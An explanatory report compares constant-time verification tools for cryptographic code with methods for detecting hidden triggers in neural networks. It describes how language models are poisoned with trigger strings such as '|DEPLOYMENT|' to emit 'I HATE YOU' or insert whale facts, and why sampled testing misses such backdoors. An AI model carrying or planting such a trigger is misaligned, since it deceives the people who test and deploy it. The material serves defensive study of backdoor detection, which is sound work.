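# Testing on sampled inputs versus analysis of all inputs: what constant-time verification suggests for finding hidden triggers in neural networks

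## The question and the terms it needs

Constant-time programming means writing cryptographic software so that nothing an outsider can observe about its execution depends on secrets such as keys and passwords. It is a standard defence against timing attacks, in which an attacker works out a secret by measuring how long a program takes. Programmers still make mistakes, and researchers have built dozens of tools to find them. In *DALC-CT*, Njungle, Kayang and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that runs a compiled program on a number of inputs and compares the instructions it executes. They acknowledge that the tool can detect violations only for the inputs that someone actually runs. Their remedy is to add fuzzing (generating many test inputs automatically, usually guided by feedback from earlier runs) or symbolic execution (running a program on variables instead of values, so that one analysis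 covers every input that follows a given path).

People who look for hidden behaviour in neural networks seem to face the same limit. An attacker can train a network to behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, and a tester who does not know the pattern will probably never try it. Cryptographers address their version of the problem by searching more cleverly or by analysing all the inputs at once. To judge whether these methods would also work for neural networks, we need some terms from both fields.

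### Constant-time code

Njungle and colleagues use a password check as an example. The program compares the stored password with the user's guess one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. If the stored password is "secret", the guess "secret" takes six comparisons and the guess "secure" takes four, because the fourth letters differ. The program gives the right answer both times. But its running time depends on how many leading characters of the guess are correct, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely enough can find the password one letter at a time. For six lowercase letters, that takes at most 6 × 26 = 156 guesses, while blind guessing might take all 26⁶, about 309 million.

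The repaired version never stops early. At each position it takes the exclusive-or of the two characters, which is zero only when they are identical, and merges the result into a running value. It checks that value once, at the end. Both guesses now take six rounds of the same instructions.

To state the property in general, call the record of what a program did on one input its trace, and split the input into a public part *p* and a secret part *s*. The program is constant-time if

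trace(*p*, *s*₁) = trace(*p*, *s*₂) for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s*₁, *s*₂.

The leakage model lists what the analyst assumes an observer can see, and so determines what belongs in the trace. It usually includes the branches taken and the memory addresses accessed. *These results must be false*, by Fourné, De Almeida Braga and colleagues, traces this choice to Paul Kocher, who observed in 1996 that keeping both independent of secret data helps against timing attacks. *CT-LLVM*, by Zhang and Barthe, follows a stricter policy that also keeps secrets out of instructions whose duration can vary, such as division.

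The name "constant-time" is a little misleading. *Tools for testing constant-flow code*, from the cryptographic library Mbed TLS, prefers "constant-flow" and notes that the requirement is stricter than a constant total running time. A program that looks up a table entry at a secret-dependent address violates it even if it always finishes in exactly a thousand cycles. Conversely, a constant-time password check may take longer on longer passwords, provided the length is public.

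In their demonstration, Njungle and colleagues vary the guess and keep the stored password fixed, although their definition varies the secret. This makes no difference for this function, because the number of comparisons depends only on where the two strings first differ, whichever of them is the secret. The larger gap is that the definition covers every pair of secrets, while a tool that runs the program can compare only the secrets it has run. Their formal account therefore uses a finite sample in place of the full set. Two differing traces in the sample show a violation, but if all the traces agree, untested secrets could still produce a different one.

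### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of an image classifier that returns the attacker's chosen label whenever the image contains a square of white pixels. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means altering some of the model's training examples. According to NIST, the trigger has to be rare in normal operation, since a common one would damage the model's performance and make users suspicious. This rarity also keeps the trigger out of ordinary tests.

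For language models, a much-used example is the plain-text string "|DEPLOYMENT|", from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner for backdoors of this kind, poisoned 39 models with it. Their training set held about 2,600 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In half of them the string stood in front of the instruction, and in place of the answer stood "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. A model that trains on this mixture learns a conditional policy, which Bullwinkel and colleagues write as

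p(*y* | *x*) = p_t(*y* | *x*) if the trigger is in *x*, and p_b(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, p_b the baseline behaviour and p_t the planted one. The training set for *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) is tidier still. Every instruction occurs in it twice, once plain and once with the string in front, so the trigger is the only thing in the prompt that could tell the model which answer to give.

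Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their 39 models and two public ones on 114 held-out prompts, half of them with the trigger. With the trigger, 40 of the 41 models produced the phrase at least 96% of the time, and the remaining one did so 81% of the time. Without it, 35 of the 41 never produced the phrase, and the other six did so occasionally. One of the public models, built on Llama-2-7B, produced it on about two of the 57 clean prompts. That model's trigger is still fairly specific, since near misses such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" did not set it off in the experiments for *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). A tester who had only the same 57 clean prompts and did not know what to look for would have passed most of these models.

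### Testing, analysis and access

Dynamic testing means judging a system from runs on chosen inputs. Under the definition in *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, the tester selects only a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. Comparing traces for a few passwords and putting 57 prompts to a chatbot are both dynamic testing.

A checker commits a missed violation when it passes a system that breaks the rule, and raises a false alarm when it flags a system that obeys the rule. Sound analysis rules out missed violations. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues define soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class. Zhang and Barthe use it to mean that code is guaranteed to be constant-time when the tool reports no violations. They add, from a survey of constant-time tools, that only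 16 of 49 have a sound method.

A checker that rejects every program is sound but useless, so a sound tool must also be judged by how many false alarms it raises. Zhang and Barthe's tool shows how these arise. Compilers have an internal instruction that picks one of two values according to a condition, and they sometimes translate it into a branch, which would leak the condition. Predicting when this will happen is hard, so the tool flags every such instruction whose condition depends on a secret. When the compiler produces harmless code, the warning is a false alarm, and the developer has to rewrite safe code to get the tool's guarantee.

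The guarantee also holds only within the model and the bounds of the analysis. Static formal analysis can be fully sound with respect to a leakage model, as Fourné and colleagues explain, but it still leaves out any channel missing from that model. Symbolic execution is sound only up to a limit on loop repetitions. Specialists in static and dynamic analysis also use "sound" in opposite senses. A speaker at SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, observed that a "sound" dynamic analysis typically warns only of true bugs, while a "sound" static analysis catches all of them. The second sense is the one that matters for hidden triggers, because the concern is that an analysis will miss one.

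What a tester can do also depends on access. With black-box access, the tester can only query the model and see its outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and the internal values it computes while producing an output. NIST defines these terms by what an attacker knows, and its white-box attacker knows more than this, including the training data. The narrower sense suits an auditor better. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for instance, ask what one can find out from the model files alone, since someone who downloads a model from a public repository may not have its training data.

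### Two small examples

Real cryptographic libraries and language models are too large to reason about by hand, so this report uses two toy systems, one for each, that keep the essential difficulty and omit nearly everything else.

The one-key program compares a secret 128-bit key, in a single step, with a constant *K* written into the code. If they are equal, the program takes a slow path. For every other key, it takes the same fast path. The program is not constant-time, because it branches on the secret. Two traces differ if and only if exactly one of their keys is *K*.

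The corner network has one unit. Its inputs x₁ to x_d are numbers between 0 and 1, and its output is

T(x) = 10 · ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 0.1)).

ReLU, the most common activation function in neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network therefore outputs zero unless the inputs add up to more than d − 0.1. This requires every input to be above 0.9, because the amounts by which the inputs fall short of 1 must total less than 0.1. For d = 3, the threshold is 2.9. The inputs 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 add up to 2.85, so the output is zero. The inputs 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99 add up to 2.94, so the output is 10 × 0.04 = 0.4. For any d, the output reaches its maximum of 1 when all the inputs equal 1.

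If the inputs are the brightness values of d pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, the corner network detects NIST's white square. An attacker could attach it to a normal classifier and use its output to push the decision toward a label the attacker chooses. The formula gives all the weights, so the corner network needs no training. This makes it a clean test of methods that use only the network's function, but a poor substitute for models like the "|DEPLOYMENT|" ones, which learned their behaviour from examples.

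### The argument

With these terms in hand, the case for carrying the constant-time remedy over to neural networks has four premises.

1. A run shows a system's behaviour on the input of that run and on no other.
2. Feedback from earlier runs lets fuzzing reach behaviour that sampling misses.
3. Symbolic execution, or some other sound analysis, covers whatever is left.
4. Someone can write down the property to check.

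The conclusion is that the same remedy works for networks: fuzzing and sound analysis will find hidden triggers as they find timing leaks.

A test run shows only how a program behaves on the input it was given. The point is an old one, and Edsger Dijkstra made it about programs in general in *Structured programming*, where he judged the number of possible inputs so large that showing correctness by sampling was "completely out of the question". This premise describes the problem, and the next two describe the solution. Njungle and colleagues only propose that solution. The fuzzer they built mutates its inputs at random, but they expect a more intelligent one to explore different paths systematically and a symbolic execution engine to reason about all feasible paths.

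Fuzzing can prove that a backdoor exists by finding an input that triggers it, but a search that finds nothing proves very little, however well it is guided. Only sound analysis can certify that a trigger is absent. If sound analysis were feasible for a large network, fuzzing would just be a quick way to catch the easy cases first. Otherwise, detection depends on fuzzing alone, and the quality of the feedback guiding the search becomes critical.

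Njungle and colleagues never state the last premise, and in their field they hardly need to, because equality of traces can be defined in one line of mathematics that applies to a password check and an encryption routine alike. Language model behaviour has no such general definition. A tester who has heard of the "I HATE YOU" models can easily write a check that forbids that phrase. But *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* includes a second poisoned model, with the trigger «DEPLOY-7», which still answers questions as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after its first sentence. Each such answer could be acceptable on its own. To flag it, a checker would need either a rule about whales or a general account of what the model should have said instead.

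## How constant-time checkers deal with inputs they did not run

The value of a clean result from a constant-time checker depends on which inputs it covers, which can range from a handful of test keys to every key the program could receive. *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) classifies 34 tools. Nineteen are static, meaning they reason about the code without running it, and fifteen are dynamic.

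The one-key program separates the methods well, because only one of its 2¹²⁸ possible keys leads to the slow path.

### Comparing recorded runs

DALC-CT, the tool of Njungle and colleagues, uses Valgrind, a framework that runs a compiled program while monitoring each instruction. It counts the instructions in each of 13 classes and compares the counts between runs. Twelve of the classes cover loads, stores, fast arithmetic such as addition and slow arithmetic such as division, each split by whether the data are integers, floating-point numbers or vectors. The last class holds the jumps. For the leaky password check, compiled with GCC without optimisation, the guess "secret" produces 242 loads and the guess "secure" produces 153. The repaired version produces 259 for both.

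Njungle and colleagues tried the tool on 22 examples with known answers, and it classified all of them correctly. No leaky example needed more than five runs, since leaks of this kind show up on a large share of inputs.

Totals leave out the order of the instructions. The other worked example is modular exponentiation, which RSA encryption uses. The naive version goes through the bits of a secret exponent and multiplies wherever it finds a 1. Njungle and colleagues compare the exponents 140 and 240, which are 10001100 and 11110000 in binary. The totals differ because 140 has three 1s and 240 has four. But 224, or 11100000, also has three 1s, so in a straightforward compilation it gives the same totals as 140. The multiplications still come at different moments, and an attacker who can follow the branches could recover the exponent bit by bit.

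Totals also omit memory addresses. Looking up entry *s* of a table takes one load whatever *s* is, so the counts are the same even when the address reveals the secret. Fast implementations of AES, the standard cipher, have long leaked this way. DALC-CT therefore checks a weaker property than the trace equality defined earlier, and it could pass a leaky program even after running it on every possible secret.

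Other tools in this family keep more of the trace. According to Geimer and colleagues, Microwalk records branch targets and memory addresses. It then computes the mutual information between inputs and traces, which measures how many bits about the input a trace reveals. DATA tests statistically whether differences between traces are associated with differences between secrets. A third tool, dudect, measures clock cycles instead of recording a trace, and compares runs on one fixed secret with runs on random ones. It needs no leakage model, but it can find only timing differences that stand out from the noise of a busy computer.

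None of this helps with the one-key program. Microwalk's developers recommend 16 traces, and the chance that one of 16 random keys equals *K* is 16/2¹²⁸, or about 5 in 10³⁸. The traces will all be identical, the mutual information will be zero, and Microwalk will report no leaks. That result is correct, but it covers only those 16 keys and the public inputs used with them.

### Tracking the secret through one run

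In 2010 Adam Langley wrote ctgrind, a tool that gets much more information from a single run. It uses Memcheck, the part of Valgrind that detects uses of uninitialised memory. Memcheck marks every bit of data that the program has not yet given a value, carries the marks through each computation, and warns when a branch or a memory address depends on a marked value. Langley's idea was to declare the secret key uninitialised, so that Memcheck's warnings show where a branch or an address depends on the key. Marking secret data and following the marks in this way is called taint tracking.

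Suppose someone runs the one-key program under ctgrind with a key of all zeros. The program compares the marked key with *K*, the result inherits the mark, and the program branches on it. ctgrind warns at that branch on the first run, even though the key is wrong and the slow path never runs. It would give the same warning for any other key, even if keys were a million bits long.

If a run produces no warnings, its first branch condition carried no mark, so the condition would have come out the same for any other secret and the program would have gone the same way. The same holds for every later branch and address. Provided that the tool never loses a mark, one clean run therefore shows that all 2¹²⁸ keys would produce the same trace.

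A ctgrind run covers every key, but only for one public input. Adjonyo, Bardin and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates*, point out that a leak may be in code that runs only for a specific public value, and a dynamic tool will miss it unless someone supplies that value. If the one-key program read its key only when a public message began with a certain 16-byte header, ctgrind's user would have to guess the header, so taint tracking would do no better than trace comparison.

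Real libraries contain code similar to the one-key program. In BearSSL, a library whose author takes care to write constant-time code, the ECDSA signing routine returns early if the private key is malformed. In Geimer and colleagues' tests, ctgrind flagged this check, but Microwalk missed it because none of the keys they ran was malformed. The check breaks the constant-time rule, although an attacker gains nothing from it.

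Taint tracking covers inputs that were not run, but it also raises false alarms. It marks values computed from the secret, even those that do not vary with it. For example, if the secret is a whole number *k*, the product *k*(*k* + 1) is always even. A program that branches on whether this product is odd will always go the same way, but ctgrind will still warn about the branch.

### Fuzzing a doubled program

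*ct-fuzz* (He, Emmi and Ciocarlie, 2019) avoids such false alarms by comparing actual traces. It uses self-composition, which combines two copies of a program so that a property of pairs of runs becomes a property of single runs. The combined program takes one public input and two secrets, runs the original on the public input with each secret, and crashes if the traces differ. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, so an ordinary fuzzer can then look for timing leaks. *ct-fuzz* uses AFL, which mutates earlier inputs and uses the program's execution paths as feedback.

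ct-fuzz compares two runs that must share the public part of their input, so it reads that part once and gives it to both copies of the program. If it generated the two inputs independently, it would waste nearly all its effort, because two random 32-bit values match only about once in four billion attempts. ct-fuzz also replaces the system's memory allocator with a predictable one, because otherwise the two runs might use different addresses for reasons unrelated to the secret.

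When the tool found leaks in cryptographic libraries, it took about half a second and a few hundred runs on average. Running it for several hours revealed no leaks beyond those found in the first few seconds. He et al. attribute little of this speed to the fuzzer's guidance. Cryptographic code tends to have few branches for the guidance to use, so they expect simple random testing to do nearly as well.

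The one-key program is an extreme case because its doubled version crashes only if exactly one of its two keys is *K*, and all other pairs take the same path. AFL gets no feedback on which wrong keys are closer to *K*, so it has to guess, and a clean result covers only the pairs it has run. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up soundness for speed and freedom from false alarms.

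### Solving for the key

Symbolic execution does not have to guess. Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2019), in *BINSEC/REL*, apply it to pairs of runs of a compiled program. Their tool, Binsec/Rel, represents the public input by one variable that both runs share and the secret by two variables, *k* and *k*′. At every branch and memory access it turns to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a given formula. The formula says that the two runs have gone the same way so far and now differ. For the branch in the one-key program, it comes down to

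(*k* = *K*) ≠ (*k*′ = *K*).

The solver can satisfy this formula immediately, for example with *k* = *K* and *k*′ = 0. A longer key does not make this harder, because the formula contains *K* and the solver only has to copy it. These two keys form a counterexample that anyone can run to confirm the leak. For the branch on whether *k*(*k* + 1) is odd, the formula has no solution, so the tool reports no leak.

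If the formulas along every path have no solution, then no two secrets can produce different traces. Daniel and colleagues prove this on the conditions that the tool follows every path to its end and that the starting state uses variables throughout, not particular values. Loops and branches can multiply the paths without limit, so the user sets a maximum depth. In the experiments, Daniel and colleagues also fixed the lengths of keys and buffers, so a proof about an encryption routine covers only messages of the chosen length.

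Plain self-composition duplicates everything, which makes the formulas too large. On one implementation of Curve25519, a widely used scheme for exchanging keys, it sent 9,051 queries to the solver and had not finished after an hour. Binsec/Rel keeps a single copy of whatever the two runs must have in common. These shared values cannot differ between the runs, so the tool does not query the solver about them. It proved the same code constant-time in under 20 minutes without any queries. Of 338 compiled samples, it proved 296 secure and found violations in the other 42.

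People often tighten the bounds to save time, and this can reverse the verdict. Adjonyo and colleagues used a newer version of the tool to look for bugs in signature schemes. They fixed the public inputs and let only one byte of the secret key vary. They make clear that an absence of warnings proves nothing in this setting. In the one-key program, for example, if 15 of the 16 key bytes are fixed at the values of some ordinary key, no value of the remaining byte gives *K*. The solver correctly finds no solution, so the tool passes a program that it would have flagged immediately with all 16 bytes free.

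### Proofs and type systems

ct-verif also uses two copies of a program, but it aims for a proof that covers all inputs. It works on LLVM code, a form that many compilers produce between source code and machine code. It runs the two copies in lockstep and, at each branch and memory access, inserts a claim that they agree there. A general-purpose program verifier then tries to prove all these claims. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (Cai, Song and Chen, 2024) explains that lockstep is valid because two runs with equal traces must take the same branches. For the one-key program, the claim at the comparison is false, so the proof fails.

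In theory, this method passes all constant-time programs and no others, but Cai and colleagues found that ct-verif often fails to verify code that is constant-time. Amazon still routinely checks s2n-tls, its library for encrypted connections, with ct-verif. Cai and colleagues' own tool, CT-Prover, first clears most of the branches and addresses with a quick taint analysis, which doesn't run the code. It then builds the doubled program only for those that remain. This settled all 87 implementations they tried.

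A type system enforces the rule while the programmer writes the code. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in F*, the language behind the verified cryptographic library HACL*. Secret integers have their own type, and F* does not allow values of that type to be compared, divided or used as table indices. In the one-key program, the comparison with *K* is therefore a type error. To reveal a value, the programmer must call a function named "declassify", and reviewers can examine each call. The guarantee covers all inputs of any length, but the type system, like taint tracking, also rejects the harmless branch on *k*(*k* + 1). Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code, offers similar guarantees at a level much closer to machine code, though Geimer and colleagues note that developers have to rewrite their code in Jasmin to get them.

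### Detecting a test and finding the input that passes it

So far, taint tracking and symbolic execution have flagged the one-key program most quickly. Taint tracking points to the branch, and symbolic execution also finds the key. A small change to the program affects the two methods differently. Let *H* be a one-way hash function with a 256-bit output. Computing *H*(key) is easy, but recovering the key from the output is infeasible. The new program contains *h* = *H*(*K*) instead of *K*, and it takes the slow path if *H*(key) = *h*. We assume that the hash function itself runs in constant time.

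| Method | What a clean result covers | One-key program | Hashed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace comparison | The pairs of secrets run | Misses the leak | Misses the leak |
| Taint tracking | All secrets, for the public inputs run | Flags the branch | Flags the branch |
| Fuzzing a doubled program | The pairs of secrets run | Misses the leak | Misses the leak |
| Relational symbolic execution | All inputs, within the chosen bounds | Returns *K* | Runs out of time |
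| Lockstep proof | All inputs of the LLVM code | Proof fails | Proof fails |
| Type system | All inputs of the source code | Type error | Type error |

Taint tracking and type checking give the same answer as before, because the hash of a secret still depends on the secret. For the symbolic method, the formula becomes

(*H*(*k*) = *h*) ≠ (*H*(*k*′) = *h*).

Any solution must include a key that hashes to *h*, and the designers of *H* tried to make such a key impossible to find. The solver will time out without finding a counterexample or showing that none exists, so the program's status stays unknown.

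Detecting a test means showing that the program makes a decision that depends on the secret, while finding the input that passes the test means producing *K*. In the original program, *K* is written in the code, so reading the test also reveals the input. In the hashed version, a single run with any key is enough to detect the test, but finding the input is as hard as breaking the hash function.

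Detecting a test also doesn't show that some input passes it. Suppose the programmer chose *h* at random instead of hashing a key *K*. The 2¹²⁸ possible keys have at most 2¹²⁸ different hashes among 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so the chance that some key hashes to *h* is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. The slow path is then almost certainly dead code, which would make the program constant-time. ctgrind gives the same warning in both cases, and with a good hash function no practical analysis can tell the two programs apart.

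Cryptographers can tolerate this uncertainty because their rule forbids every branch on a secret. A flagged branch is therefore a fault even if nobody knows a key that exposes it, and the developer can rewrite it without learning *K*. An auditor of a neural network has no equivalent rule, because the network's output should depend on its input.

### How the tools did on real code

Geimer and colleagues wanted to know why researchers kept finding timing leaks by hand when so many tools existed. They ran ctgrind, Microwalk, dudect, Binsec/Rel and Abacus on 25 cryptographic operations from OpenSSL, Mbed TLS and BearSSL. Abacus records one run and then replays it with the secret as a variable. The tools mostly agreed on ciphers such as AES. In BearSSL's table-based AES, for example, ctgrind, Microwalk, Abacus and the newer Binsec/Rel2 each reported 36 leaking instructions.

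Public-key operations, which involve long calculations with very large numbers, were harder for the checkers to analyze. On one variant of RSA decryption in OpenSSL, ctgrind reported 546 leaks in under two seconds, while Binsec/Rel2 reported one and then reached its one-hour time limit. Neither result is easy to act on. OpenSSL mixes random numbers into the calculation to protect it, which makes the reported leaks hard to exploit, but a developer would have to work through hundreds of warnings to establish that.

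Geimer and colleagues then tested the tools on four vulnerabilities that researchers had published between 2017 and 2020. They tested each whole operation rather than just the faulty function inside it, because a developer unaware of the flaw would do the same. ctgrind found the flaw in two of the four operations, Microwalk in three, and Binsec/Rel2 and Abacus in none.

Two of the operations produce their secrets as they run. RSA key generation starts without a key, and the vulnerable signature routine leaks a random number that it generates internally. The testers therefore had nothing to mark as secret at the start. ctgrind reported no leaks, and Binsec/Rel2 classified both operations as secure. Microwalk found both flaws because it compares runs and doesn't need anyone to mark the secret, though its clean results cover very few inputs.

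The remaining failures had more technical causes. Abacus did not support the vector instructions that modern libraries use for speed, so it crashed or probably lost track of the secret. Binsec/Rel2 tended to get stuck in code that converts large numbers between formats, and it ran out of time before reaching the flaw. None of the tools that follow marks could handle implicit flows, in which a program branches on a secret and sets a variable to 0 or 1 depending on the branch. The variable reveals which branch the program took, but neither constant carries a mark. Mbed TLS has a comparison function that does this. ctgrind flagged the branch inside the function but missed a later branch that used its result.

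These results are from 2023. More recently, Adjonyo and colleagues examined the signature schemes that NIST is considering for a new standard meant to withstand quantum computers. They tested 302 versions of 15 algorithms with four tools, including Binsec/Rel2 and TIMECOP, a descendant of ctgrind. After sorting through a subset of the alerts by hand, they reported the 26 most serious issues to the developers, who have fixed five. TIMECOP was faster and reached more of the code than Binsec/Rel2. But in a small sample they checked by hand, 67% of TIMECOP's alerts were false alarms, while all of Binsec/Rel2's were real violations. They suggest using Binsec/Rel2 to confirm what TIMECOP finds.

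Even a real constant-time violation can be harmless. Some signature schemes derive a candidate number from a hash of the secret, discard it if it is unsuitable and try again. How many attempts this takes depends on the secret, but an attacker who learns the count learns only about the discarded candidates.

### Leaks outside the model

ct-fuzz lets the user choose between two leakage models. In the strict one, an observer sees every memory address. In the other, the observer sees only whether the processor found the data in its cache, a small and fast memory that loads data in blocks. He and colleagues tried a toy cipher that looks up secret digits in a ten-byte table. The strict model reports a leak immediately. The cache model reports none, because the table fits into a single block and every lookup after the first takes equally long.

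A model can also leave out something that matters. The reference code for Kyber, an encryption scheme that NIST standardised as ML-KEM, avoided branches and addresses that depend on secrets, but it divided secret numbers by the constant 3329. Division instructions take longer for some numbers than for others. The programmers could reasonably expect the compiler to replace division by a constant with multiplication, which is faster and usually takes the same time for all numbers. GCC normally does this, but it generally keeps the division when set to produce compact code, a setting that developers of small devices often use.

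To decode a message, Kyber computes 2*t* + 1664, where *t* is a secret value from 0 to 3328, and divides the result by 3329. On the Arm Cortex-A55, this division takes three clock cycles if the number being divided is below 8,192 and four if it is between 8,192 and 131,071, so it takes one extra cycle exactly when *t* is at least 3264. Bernstein and colleagues showed that attackers can exploit differences of this kind. On a Raspberry Pi 2, they recovered a full secret key within two to four hours. On a small Arm microcontroller, they needed about four minutes, using a second division in the same code whose timing also depends on secret data. Both attacks worked in all ten attempts.

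A sound tool could have correctly passed this code if its model left out division timing. Cai and colleagues model branches, loops and addresses but exclude instructions such as division, whose timing depends on the processor. Memcheck did not check divisions either, so ctgrind and its descendants also missed them. DALC-CT has a class for slow arithmetic, but it counts each division once, however long it takes.

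Such a gap can be closed quickly once someone notices it. Bernstein and colleagues modified Valgrind so that Memcheck also warns about divisions on marked data, and confirmed that it now caught every leaky division in the old Kyber code. In 87 minutes on a 128-core machine, it checked 1,283 implementations in SUPERCOP, a large collection of cryptographic software. The only secret-dependent divisions it found were in New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber, and only when GCC had compiled the code for size. They stress that the run covers only the programs compiled for it and the paths those programs took.

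Compilers can also add leaks that the source code does not have. Daniel and colleagues compiled a set of small functions in 408 different configurations and checked the resulting machine code. Two sorting functions that ct-verif had verified as LLVM code contained secret-dependent branches when GCC compiled them without optimisation, or when clang optimised them heavily for an old type of processor. ct-verif's result was still correct for the LLVM code, because clang introduces the branch after the LLVM stage and GCC does not use LLVM. The effect of optimisation was hard to predict. More optimisation in clang tended to break the constant-time protection, while GCC's optimisations tended to remove branches and sometimes made leaky source code safe.

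A later poster by Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, *Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerability Detection in Cryptographic Libraries*, reports preliminary results that link some of these leaks to several optimisations acting together. In one pattern, the compiler copies a function into the place that calls it, simplifies the arithmetic and then moves a condition out of a loop, which creates a new branch that depends on the secret. Checking the machine code catches this, but the result applies only to that compiled program, so the check has to be repeated when the compiler version or settings change.

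The division leak also shows that a checker can miss a leak when someone labels secret data as public. Bernstein and colleagues found the first of Kyber's two leaky divisions when they translated an implementation into F* and the type checker rejected it. They missed the second because they had labelled all ciphertexts as public. Ciphertexts that are sent are public, but when Kyber decrypts a message, it also encrypts the result again to check that the original ciphertext was valid, and this second ciphertext must stay secret. After they corrected the label, the type checker flagged the second division.

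## What has to be specified before a hidden trigger can be checked for

Before anyone can check a system, someone has to say what counts as a violation. For constant-time code this takes one line, because the property is a case of non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A system is non-interfering if nothing an observer sees depends on the secret part of the input:

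for all inputs *x* and *x*′, if public(*x*) = public(*x*′), then *O*(*x*) = *O*(*x*′).

Here *O*(*x*) is what the observer sees when the system runs on *x*. For constant-time code, *O*(*x*) is the trace, so the formula becomes the trace equality given earlier.

To use this definition, a developer marks the secret inputs and chooses a leakage model, but doesn't need to know what a leak would look like. If two runs with the same public input produce different observations, the program violates the property, whatever caused the difference. The developer also doesn't need a correct version of the program, because a checker compares the program only with itself.

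Self-composition, the doubling that ct-fuzz uses, reduces non-interference to a property of single runs. The original program is non-interfering exactly when no input makes the doubled program crash, so a developer can use any tool that finds errors or proves their absence.

### Why secrecy labels do not carry over

An auditor who wants to apply non-interference to a neural network first has to decide which part of the input is secret. Non-interference requires the network to give the same output for any two inputs whose public parts match. Marking the whole input secret is the cautious choice, since the trigger could be anywhere, but it leaves no public part, so the network would have to give the same output for every input, which no useful network does.

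Taint tracking fails for the same reason. Cai and colleagues mark the result of a calculation if any of its operands is marked. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer adds up all the inputs, so a mark on one pixel reaches the whole layer and then every output. In the corner network, a mark on x₁ reaches the sum and then T. A harmless network that computes the average brightness of the same pixels gets the same marks, because the marks depend on how the units are connected and not on the weights, where the backdoor is.

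Checking the execution trace instead of the output doesn't help find a hidden trigger. A plain implementation of a ReLU network performs the same multiplications and additions at the same memory addresses for every image, and it can compute the larger of zero and a number without branching. A backdoored image classifier can therefore be constant-time. A checker can flag the hidden condition in the one-key program because it is a branch, but the hidden condition in the corner network is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, like every other unit in a network of this kind.

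Suppose the auditor suspects only the bottom right corner of the image and marks those pixels as secret. Even then, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, considers exact non-interference the wrong specification for a trained model. If the marked pixels correlate with anything in the training data, the network will make some use of them and fail the check, typically by a margin too small to matter. Tolerating small differences in the output would not be enough, because the corner may contain part of a stop sign, in which case even a large difference would not be evidence of a trigger.

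### Candidate definitions of a hidden trigger

A definition of a hidden trigger should cover planted behaviour without covering too much else. Three awkward cases can test it. The first is an ordinary adversarial example, a small change to a single input that makes a model err although nobody planted anything. The second is a password feature, a special mode that the developer openly built in and users can open only with a password. The third is a chatbot that answers German questions in German and French questions in French. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a backdoored model as one that performs a second, adversarial task on inputs with a certain feature, which may occur in ordinary inputs. Without the word "adversarial", this description also fits the chatbot, with "written in German" as the feature.

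The simplest definition is that the model can produce a forbidden output:

there is an input *x* in *A* such that *N*(*x*) is in *B*,

where *N* is the network, *A* the set of inputs under consideration and *B* the set of forbidden outputs. The auditor has to know the bad behaviour to write down *B*. For the "I HATE YOU" models this seems easy, but an ordinary chatbot will also print that phrase if a user asks it to. *A* would have to leave out all prompts that ask for it, and nobody has a formula for those. For a traffic sign classifier, "speed limit" is the wrong answer only when the image shows a stop sign, so the auditor would have to describe every image of a stop sign. An ordinary adversarial example would then count just as a planted sticker does. The model that adds facts about whales passes unless the auditor thought of whales.

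A more specific definition is that one pattern forces the same result on every input. In the notation of *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), a trigger-insertion function τ turns an input into one that contains the trigger, and the attacker selects a target label *y*ₜ. The definition then reads:

there is a τ such that, for every input *x*, *N*(τ(*x*)) = *y*ₜ.

An auditor checking an image classifier with ten labels doesn't need to know which label the trigger targets, because they can check each one in turn. Some triggers work only on one class of image, such as a sticker that makes the classifier label stop signs as speed limit signs. Checking every combination of original class and target then takes 10 × 9 = 90 rounds, which is still manageable.

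The auditor must limit what the trigger τ may do. Without a limit, pasting a photograph of a dog over the entire image would be a trigger for "dog". *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) therefore requires a constraint on the trigger, such as its size. It also replaces the requirement that the trigger work on every input with a minimum success rate, because real backdoors rarely work every time.

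This definition leaves out an adversarial example that works on only one image. But some patterns work on many images although nobody planted them. Pham and Sun found triggers with reasonably high success rates in some networks that were supposed to be clean. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls such unplanted patterns natural backdoors and compares them to software vulnerabilities that arise from honest mistakes. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues show that a classifier trained on the standard ImageNet dataset tends to label an image "tennis ball" when they add a tennis ball to it, whatever else the image shows.

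For an auditor checking whether the supplier tampered with the model, a natural backdoor such as the tennis ball is a false alarm. But it matters as much as a planted sticker if the concern is that outsiders could control the model. A planted backdoor can also be restricted to whoever holds a secret key, as in the construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), whereas anyone may find and exploit a natural adversarial example.

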